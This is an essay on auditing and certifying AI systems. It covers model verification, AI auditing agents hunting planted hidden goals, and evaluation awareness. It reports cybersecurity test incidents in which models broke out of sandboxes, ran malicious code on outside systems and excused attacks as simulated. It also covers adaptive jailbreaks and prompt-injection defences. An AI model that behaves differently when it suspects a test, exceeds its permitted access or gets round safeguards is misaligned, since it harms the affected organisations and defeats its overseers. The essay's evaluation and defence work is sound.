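Suppose the maker of the hospital chatbot needs the FDA's authorisation and plans to retrain the model every three months. Its plan might require each new version to answer 2,000 questions about doses with no more errors than the previous version. Before the first update reaches a patient, the FDA could object that 2,000 questions are too few, or that none concern children. Ostrel has no such reviewer for its applicant-ranking tool in Europe, where it writes and judges its own plan.

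Advance approval suits changes that the manufacturer can foresee and control. If a chatbot runs on a supplier's model, its maker may not know what the supplier will change next, so the plan can specify little more than the tests that a new model must pass. Tests can miss failures, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic update. The plan therefore depends on the quality of its tests, and somebody needs to revise them when a new kind of failure appears.

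### Proving which model is running

An audit finding about one model is of little use to a customer who receives a different one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider might, deliberately or not, serve a smaller model, a compressed copy, a retrained variant or another model entirely.

Customers mostly have to trust the provider that a safety assessment still applies to the model they are using. Seven of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they access is the one tested. The obstacle is only partly technical. Replicate, a hosting company, labels every model version with a hash, a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later check whether it has changed.

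Without such a label, an auditor can compare a service's answers with those of the claimed model. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that existing tests compare the service with only one configuration of the model. An honest provider that changes its system prompt can therefore appear to be cheating.

Cryptography offers stronger evidence. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a scheme in which the auditor sends random queries like an ordinary user and verifies that the provider processed them with the claimed model, without seeing the model's parameters. The scheme adds little overhead to running the model, but it assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of queries. At that rate, 29 checks would give a 95% chance of catching the provider if every check were reliable. If the provider cheated on only 1% of queries, the same chance would require about 300 checks.

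*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) says these methods aren't ready for the largest models. It also stresses that evidence of which code ran doesn't show that the code behaved well. If Ostrel's agent was easy to fool during the audit, a perfect proof of identity would show only that the retailer has that same agent.

### Using AI to audit AI

Audits would be less out of date by the time they finished if they took days instead of months, and AI systems can already do part of the work. Researchers test how well they do it by giving a model a hidden flaw and seeing whether an AI auditor finds it.

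In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent discovered a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Pooling many such agents' findings raised the figure to 42%. A second agent wrote tests for particular behaviours, and in 88% of attempts it distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations at once, but a person had to review the suspicious ones.

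*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the models, and 58% of the time with the best additional tool. The scoring was generous, since the investigator had ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all if those models had also had the stronger training against confessing. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better.

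Human reviewers still add a good deal to automated audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an automated auditor on three models trained to misbehave and two sound ones. The auditor exposed one of the three misbehaving models on its own and all three with a human reviewer, who also cleared both sound models. But people aren't a reliable standard either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), the best AI auditor fully identified 32% of planted flaws and human auditors 17%, and at one threshold the humans also flagged 31% of the sound work.

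False alarms matter even more when an AI auditor watches a system all day. *AgentForesight* (2026) reports false-alarm rates for auditors that follow AI agents at work and try to spot the step where things go wrong. A model trained for the job raised false alarms on 2.4% of sound runs, compared with 43% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 86% for GPT-4.1. If Ostrel's agent handled 10,000 refund requests properly in a month, the specialised auditor would raise about 240 false alarms and DeepSeek's model about 4,300. Ostrel could hire someone to check 240 alarms, but it would probably start ignoring them if there were 4,300.

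On this evidence, AI auditors are useful for repeating tests after every update and for choosing what people should read. They can't yet support a clean certificate on their own, because even the best one in AuditBench missed four in ten planted flaws, and an auditor with that record may easily miss a real one. Auditors should also use the same AI judge each time they test a system. Kaplan points out that a judge's constant biases largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. If the judge has changed too, nobody can tell whether the system or the judge drifted.

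### What an annual audit can cover

Brundage and colleagues recommend examining governance, safety culture, security practices and incident response once or twice a year. Findings in these areas go out of date slowly because change usually means hiring people, reorganising teams or rebuilding systems. If Halvern's governance changes materially once every two years, a two-month audit and a one-year certificate give the 72% in the last row of the table above, which is an imperfect but reasonable basis for an annual audit. A sudden event, such as the dismissal of a safety team, should still lead to an earlier review.

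The annual audit in Illinois fits this pattern fairly well, because it mainly examines whether Halvern followed its own framework. A finding that Halvern did so in 2028 will still be correct in 2030, as will a SOC 2 report on last year's controls. But as the finding gets older, it gives readers less reason to expect that Halvern is still following its framework.

A yearly test of a model's behaviour is too infrequent, but an annual auditor can examine how a company handles its updates. At Ostrel, the auditor could pick 20 of last year's 54 changes, check that somebody tested each one before release and repeat a few of the tests. This would catch a company that skips testing, but it might not have caught the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, since both had tested their changes. The auditor would also have to judge whether the tests were broad enough to find problems nobody was looking for.

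OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests and let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics look good. Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. A yearly audit is a good way to check whether the companies have kept these promises.

A certificate could reflect the difference by carrying two expiry dates. The findings on Ostrel's procedures might stay valid for a year. The findings on the agent's behaviour would expire after three months or at the next change of model, whichever came first, unless the agent passed the auditor's tests again.

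## Can testers measure what a model can do and how it will behave?

Retesting a system after every update helps only if the tests are informative. An auditor sees a model's answers to a few thousand questions and has to infer how it will answer millions of others. That inference has a statistical limit and rests on hard-to-check assumptions about the tests.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose Halvern's model gives no dangerous answers in 5,000 independent tests. The rule of three, used earlier for the hospital's chatbot, lets the auditor say with 95% confidence only that the model fails less than 3 times in 5,000. At that limit, 100 million uses could still produce up to 60,000 dangerous answers. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a dangerous answer, and someone would have to grade them all.

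The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use. If all 5,000 questions come from a pharmacology textbook, the result sets no limit on how often the model fails when a worried parent types half a sentence about a feverish child, and adding 50,000 more textbook questions wouldn't change that.

Auditors can produce many test questions cheaply by having a machine write them, but the questions will be less varied. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared machine-written questions with questions people asked to find out whether they were talking to an AI. The human questions were far more diverse. They also depended on the situation, and people were much less likely to ask outright in a dating scenario.

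Repeating questions doesn't make up for having too few of them. A tester who asks the model 50 questions 100 times each gets 5,000 results. But even if all the answers are sound, the model could still get up to 6% of similar questions wrong, because the rule of three applies to the 50 questions rather than the 5,000 results.

A small change to a question can affect whether a model answers it correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, in sets of four slightly different versions of the same task. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models failed that version in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three only 11 times in total. A tester who used only one of those three would have thought that the models could solve the puzzle.

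Testers can't rely on their own sense of what is easy. Across 19 kinds of task, the models tended to do worse where people did better. A pharmacist who sees a chatbot handle difficult drug interactions might not check whether it can read the label in a photo of a packet, a kind of task the models often got wrong.

### A model's best and worst performance

A benchmark is saturated when so many models score close to full marks that it no longer distinguishes between them. Kelly and colleagues show that saturation can hide large differences between models. They ran each prompt six times and used the results to calculate how each model would do in 16 attempts at a task, four at each of its four versions. When only one of the 16 attempts had to succeed, 14 of the 18 models scored 100%, including GPT-6.2 Astra and the much cheaper Gemini 3.6 Flash. When all 16 had to succeed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored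 92.4% and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7%.

The usual measure, accuracy on a single attempt, also understates how much models differ in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind when all 16 attempts had to succeed. Ostrel needs the stricter measure because a shopper who gets a wrong decision isn't helped by the agent usually getting the same request right.

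How a model's errors are distributed also matters. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right. If its errors had been spread evenly, it would have succeeded 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time. It did much better because it failed roughly a dozen prompts nearly every time and rarely failed the rest. An auditor can warn customers about a fixed weakness if the tests find it. Random errors are easier to find but harder to guard against, since any answer might contain one. Averaged across the models, each type of error accounted for about half of the shortfall.

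Kelly and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard for models by keeping only prompts on which at least one model from a small panel had failed. The scores are therefore not failure rates for ordinary requests.

Contamination can also make a benchmark misleading. It occurs when the benchmark's questions end up in a model's training data and the model recalls the answers instead of working them out. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model overlooked a detail the researchers had changed, and either solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. The same habit would have produced a correct answer to the original puzzle.

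Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 new prompts and published only 112 of them. Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from checking whether they are fair, and a tester who sends them to Halvern's servers still reveals them to Halvern. The tester needs a contract that forbids Halvern from training on the questions, and probably a supply of new ones.

### How hard the tester tried

A tester with too little time or money may underestimate a model. Finding the settings, tools and instructions that bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it can be expensive. Kelly and colleagues varied only how much the models reasoned before answering. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed the 16-attempt test on 8% of tasks at minimum reasoning and 44.7% at the high setting. For Gemini 4 Neon, the difference between low and maximum effort was about one point. Because the effect varied so much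 between models, no standard correction could convert a low-effort result into a high-effort one.

Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, also matters. UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and according to techUK, a trade association, its first trends report found that scaffolding remains a key factor in what the best systems can do. A tester with a week and a plain chat window may conclude that Halvern's model can't do something that a better-funded team or a determined attacker could get it to do in a month.

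How much elicitation an audit needs depends on the claim being tested. To find out how Ostrel's agent treats shoppers, the tester should use the settings that Ostrel sells, because those are the ones shoppers will encounter. But if Halvern claims that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, the tester should try the strongest version that somebody could plausibly assemble. Either way, the audit report should state what tools the testers had and how long they tried, so that readers can judge whether the model lacks a capability or the test was too rushed to find it.

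### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are probably being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. An early study by the MATS research programme and Apollo Research used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at distinguishing tests from real conversations, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. More recently, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

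A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for signs of an effect. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found strong signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says almost nothing about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

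A model that detects a test can look either better or worse than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem point out in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that such a model may try harder to pass, but may also comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake.

In a worst case, a model would suspect a test in 96% of tests, behave perfectly whenever it did, and never suspect one in real use. Only 200 of the auditor's 5,000 tests would then show how the model behaves in real use. Even if it passed every test, it could still fail in up to 1.5% of real uses. That is up to 1.5 million failures in 100 million uses, compared with up to 60,000 if all 5,000 tests were informative. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but a high rate of suspicion makes it harder to rule out.

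Models may also adapt to the person who seems to be asking. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published an experiment with Transluce, a non-profit research lab. They gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, a quarter of them well-known people in AI. Claude gave these people slightly more hesitant answers than it gave ordinary Americans. Its stated confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower on average, and the marks it gave to other answers were 0.11 lower out of 10.

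Effects this small would rarely change the outcome of an audit, but the effects were larger for a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies, and 22 reported lower confidence to Askell.

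An auditor can avoid part of the problem by keeping names and work e-mail addresses out of the tests. But Zhong and colleagues warn that tests with invented names may miss how a model treats real, important people. Reading the model's reasoning is also becoming less useful as a check. In the comparison across companies, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30% of its reasoning, while the newest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

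### Sampling real use

One remedy is to examine how a model behaves in real use. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that nobody should trust test environments alone and that auditors need to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". If Ostrel gave an auditor 5,000 refund conversations picked at random from last month, the sample would reflect that month's actual use, and the agent would have had little indication that it was being tested.

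Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't let anyone anticipate new problems before they happen. This is a serious limitation for Halvern, which has no real-world use to sample before it releases a model. Even after release, a random sample is unlikely to include anyone trying to build a weapon.

Chiodo's method is better for estimating how often a running product makes common mistakes, but Steinhardt's objection is decisive for rare or new dangers. An auditor of Ostrel should probably do mostly sampling, and an auditor of Halvern mostly planned tests. Sampling also requires someone to read customers' private conversations and recognise failures. Ostrel can compare a refund with its order records, but a wrong dose may look fine to anyone who isn't a pharmacist.

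### Tests that reached real systems

Several cybersecurity tests in 2026 put outsiders at risk. In these tests, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of such an environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

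A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told in their instructions that they had no access. The error was in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the case that worries Anthropic most, malicious software from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed anything.

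Anthropic's search had also missed an incident from January. After finding it in August, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as severe. The three incidents known in July came from only six runs, or about one in every 23,500. This isn't a proper failure rate, because the runs involved different models and exercises. If it were, an auditor who ran 5,000 tests would have an 81% chance of seeing no such incident.

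UK AISI also had an incident that month, but it had allowed internet access deliberately. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of an exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute found no resulting harm, partly because the maintainer of an open-source project caught and rejected the malicious code. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

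A specialist company and a national institute had both run unsafe tests, so a good reputation isn't enough to show that a tester is safe. Anyone who tests dangerous capabilities should have to prove they can do it safely, as laboratories that handle dangerous germs do. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal the environment and check the seal before every evaluation, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and tell the model what is off limits. It also asks them to monitor each run live and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

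An accreditation body could check all of these. It could also leave a connection open in a trial environment to see whether the tester finds it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests. Its standard now is that the environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

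However, safer tests may be less informative. UK AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. A sealed network with a list of forbidden actions is less realistic, and a model may more easily recognise it as a test. A competent tester has to contain the model and still get informative results. A certificate that covered only containment would reward testers for running less informative tests.

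### When evaluators disagree

Two competent evaluators can get very different results from the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of UK AISI's 43 runs with the model (21%). In Anthropic's simulation of such exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Anthropic warns that the 82% figure is probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

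The choice of scenario can matter just as much. The newer Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33% of runs of that exercise. Another set of tests looked for attempts to break out of the environment during ordinary programming work, and it made none. An auditor who ran only the programming tests could have reported no problems.

Evaluators also disagree about what a result means. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour, since the models had apparently believed everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task. It also regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

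Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The answer matters to customers because better training should carry over into real use, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test would not.

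In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators not to excuse harmful actions on this basis. In UK AISI's own simulations, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets weren't real, and it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The advice seems right, because in the real incidents the models used similar reasoning and were wrong.

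Even a simple benchmark involves judgement. Kelly and colleagues had two AI judges classify the causes of 1,492 failures, and the judges agreed on 84% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63% on the strictest measure, but would have scored 67.4% if refusals to answer hadn't counted as failures. Auditors should therefore publish their grading rules along with their scores.

### Which claims tests can support

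Tests can show that a model has a capability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, worded its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 accordingly. It stated firmly that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, basing this largely on work the model had done well. It was "uncertain" whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

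When a model succeeds at a task, the tester still needs to check the result, since the model may have memorized the answer or got lucky, but repeating the task with new questions can show this fairly quickly. A failure has many more possible explanations, including poor tools, the wrong questions and a model that deliberately underperformed.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still make it wrong |
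|---|---|---|
| Ostrel's agent can refund an order that never existed | One confirmed case | A fault in the test |
| The agent gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests wrong | About 3,000 real requests, picked at random, with no errors | A change in the agent or its shoppers |
| The agent gets fewer than 1 in a million ordinary requests wrong | About 3 million such requests with no errors | The same changes, or a few mistakes in grading |
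| Halvern's model can't help anyone build a weapon | Failed attempts by well-funded experts with the best tools | A more skilful team, or a model that held back |

Claims about behaviour in unfamiliar situations are the hardest to support. Anthropic's own pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as in the incidents. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, but calls designing tests that represent real deployment an open research problem.

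When testers find no dangerous behavior, an auditor can still give readers useful information by describing the search instead of vouching for the model. A reader can check and weigh a claim such as "Ten specialists spent 200 hours on this version with these tools and got no dangerous help." If the auditor writes only that the model is safe, a hospital can't tell whether anyone asked the model about children's doses.

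## Can a certificate hold against attackers who adapt?

Testers can estimate the rate of accidental failures from a sample, but an attacker searches for an input that works. Suppose one message in a million leads Ostrel's agent to refund an order that never existed. Honest shoppers, who send 10,000 requests a month, would trigger the fault about once every eight years. A thief whose program sends three million different messages has a 95% chance of finding it. The thief can then reuse or sell the message, and the original rate no longer matters. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so they usually need far fewer attempts.

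In a jailbreak, users get a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, e-mail or other material that the model reads while working for someone else.

### Why a fixed test loses its value

A published list of attacks loses value because developers can train a model to refuse those attacks and attackers can try others. Keeping the list secret, as MLCommons does with AILuminate, doesn't stop attackers, who can invent new attacks without knowing which ones the testers used.

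OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that improvement is probably real, since OpenAI changed how it trains the model to refuse. But a customer can learn little from the figure about how Astra would do against an attacker who had spent a week studying it.

Checklists of controls also go out of date, though more slowly. HITRUST's *AI is Accelerating Threats. Assurance has to Keep Up* points out that a control can work as designed and still no longer be enough. HITRUST sensibly uses data on real attacks to update its requirements. It also advertises that 99.62% of the environments it certifies are free of breaches. But careful companies are more likely to seek certification, so without a figure for similar uncertified companies, nobody can tell how much of that result is due to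 HITRUST.

### How defences did against testers who adapted

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the 12 had let through almost no attacks in their original tests, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that had stopped up to 99% of the attacks in a standard test stopped fewer than 5% of the adapted ones. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario, while fixed attacks, which weren't adapted to the defence, succeeded in none.

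The researchers gave their attacks plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure the minimum resources an attack needs. Their results therefore show that these defences can fail, but not whether an attacker with ordinary resources could beat them.

Later studies found similar gaps. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested defences for agents that use websites on a person's behalf. With one defence, attackers compromised the agent in 15.9% of fixed tests and 80.6% of adaptive ones. With another, the rate rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%. A buyer who saw only the fixed scores would have chosen the first defence, although adaptive attackers beat it more often.

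*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep information secret. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

Ostrel could use the same idea. Before paying a refund, its payment software could look up the order number and refuse if no such order exists. This check would hold even if a thief persuaded the agent, and an auditor could confirm that by reading the code. It would deal with most of the retailer's original worry, but it wouldn't stop a shopper from talking the agent into refunding a real order that doesn't qualify, because deciding whether an order qualifies requires judgement. A hospital has the same difficulty, since no simple rule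 can pick out every wrong answer about medicines.

### What it costs to break in

A certificate could state how much effort an attack takes instead of promising that no attack will work. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, has long rated safes this way. A safe might earn a label for resisting skilled attackers with common tools for 15 or 30 minutes.

On this measure, the best-protected models have improved a great deal. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of harmful requests) in the first system, and more than seven hours in the second. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against unusually well, and the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. How hard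 a model was to attack depended mainly on how much work its developer had put into safeguards, and more capable models weren't noticeably harder to attack.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the figure at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It stresses that this "is not a certificate of safety".

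That warning is justified. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's article, cites OpenAI documentation saying that UK AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was launched, some within hours. This doesn't necessarily conflict with FAR.AI's result, because OpenAI fixed the attacks UK AISI reported and FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker. But a label of "over $14,000" would have given buyers a poor idea of what expert attackers could do.

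A safe's rating also lasts longer than a model's because every burglar has to do the drilling. The first person to attack a chatbot may need seven hours to find a method that works, but anyone who learns the method can copy it. The chatbot's rating therefore measures the time it takes to find an attack, and the time needed to break the model can fall to almost nothing once someone posts the attack online.

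### How fast flaws now come to light

AI has made searching for flaws in ordinary software much faster. The models UK AISI had tested by October 2025 still rarely succeeded beyond the first stage of one of its simulated networks for hacking exercises. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest such network the institute had built.

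*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed roughly the same. If the share is steady while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too, even though any single flaw is still unlikely to be exploited.

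Repairs have not kept up. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in it marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed. The true rate may be higher, since maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger. They also had little time to fix the most recently reported flaws.

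Even long expert review can miss a serious weakness. HAWK is a digital signature scheme (a mathematical method for proving that a message is authentic) meant to withstand future quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had gone through two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard before AI helped uncover the weakness.

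Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For a small version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to break a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but restoring the original strength would require doubling the key size, which would remove many of the reasons to choose HAWK. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

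The review process worked in one sense, because nobody was using HAWK yet and Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June, before publishing it on 28 July. But a certificate issued in May stating that HAWK was secure would have held for about two months, although one stating that experts had reviewed it for two years would still be correct today.

Checking such discoveries also takes time. Mythos took about a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. An assurance body that receives hundreds of AI-written flaw reports will have the same problem.

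### What older security certification got right and wrong

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, dates from the 1990s. A licensed laboratory examines a product against a detailed statement of its security claims. The certificate names the exact version and configuration examined, so buyers know what it covers. Many AI certificates would benefit from the same precision.

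But that precision made the certificates go out of date quickly. Microsoft obtained one for Windows 2000 in 2002, and customers who installed later security patches were, strictly speaking, no longer running the certified version. This gave them a reason not to install the patches. The security profile behind the certificate also assumed that users were well managed and not hostile. A careful reader could have discovered that the certificate therefore didn't cover threats like the Blaster worm, which spread across the internet in 2003 through computers running Windows 2000 and its successor.

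Penetration tests come closer to a real attack. A company hires specialists to break into its systems, and they change their approach as they learn. Under the payment card industry's security standard, companies must fix the exploitable weaknesses found and test again. But the company sets the scope and budget, which limits what a test can show. If it hires two people for a week and excludes its payment system, a clean report shows only that they found no exploitable weaknesses in the other systems they tested that week.

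Bug bounties pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. They can run all year and attract people the company would not have thought to hire. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites earlier research which found that bounties bring in more reports, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work. But a month with few reports is hard to interpret, because there may have been few flaws to find or the reward may have been too small to make looking worthwhile.

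The three methods could work well together for Ostrel. Its certificate would name the agent's version, describe what the hired attackers tried and for how long, and confirm that anyone who later finds a flaw can report it and be paid.

### Certifying the ability to respond

Since attackers will eventually find a flaw, a certificate could cover how well a company finds flaws, receives reports of them and fixes them. An auditor can measure this, and the certificate can stay accurate after a new attack appears.

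A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose people discover serious new attacks on Halvern's model at random, *L* times a year, and each one works for an average of *w* days before Halvern blocks it. The chance that at least one is usable on any given day is:

1 − exp(−*Lw*/365)

With 12 attacks a year and 14 days to block each one, the chance is 37%. If Halvern cuts the delay to two days, the chance falls to 6%, even though the model has just as many flaws. The delay starts when the first attacker finds the flaw, not when Halvern hears of it, so a good way to report flaws also shortens the delay.

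The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was an early example of a response under pressure to a newly found bypass. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, two governments and outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before its launch on 9 June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the US government learned of a narrower bypass that researchers at Amazon had found. The government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

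Anthropic objected that weaker models could do everything the bypass revealed, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it tested the claim on other models. The government also had a reasonable case for caution, because developers and officials had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one.

Access returned on 1 July with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless programming requests more often. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show what a determined attacker could do by varying the technique.

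Anthropic and several other companies have since drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to obtain. Certifiers could use such a scale to match consequences to severity. A minor bypass might require only a note in the public record, while a severe one would suspend the certificate until an outside tester had confirmed the repair.

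An auditor would need measures that a company can't easily game.

| What the certificate could report | How an auditor could check it | How a company might game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a person answers a report | Send a realistic report under another name | Answer quickly and do nothing |
| Time until a fix, by severity | Compare the reporter's dates with the company's | Grade serious flaws as minor |
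| Whether the fix holds | Have testers try variations on the attack | Block only the version in the report |
| Harmless requests that the fix blocks | Rerun a sample of ordinary requests | Test only requests that are far from the blocked topic |

Fast repairs don't make up for careless design. If Halvern ships a model that anyone can jailbreak for $58, it shouldn't earn a certificate by promptly fixing the first hundred complaints. A fixed set of tests is still useful as a minimum. FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards consists of known attacks that other developers already defend against. Failing it shows that a model has a weakness its developer could have avoided, though a model that passes may still be easy for an expert to break.

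### Who can report a flaw, and at what risk

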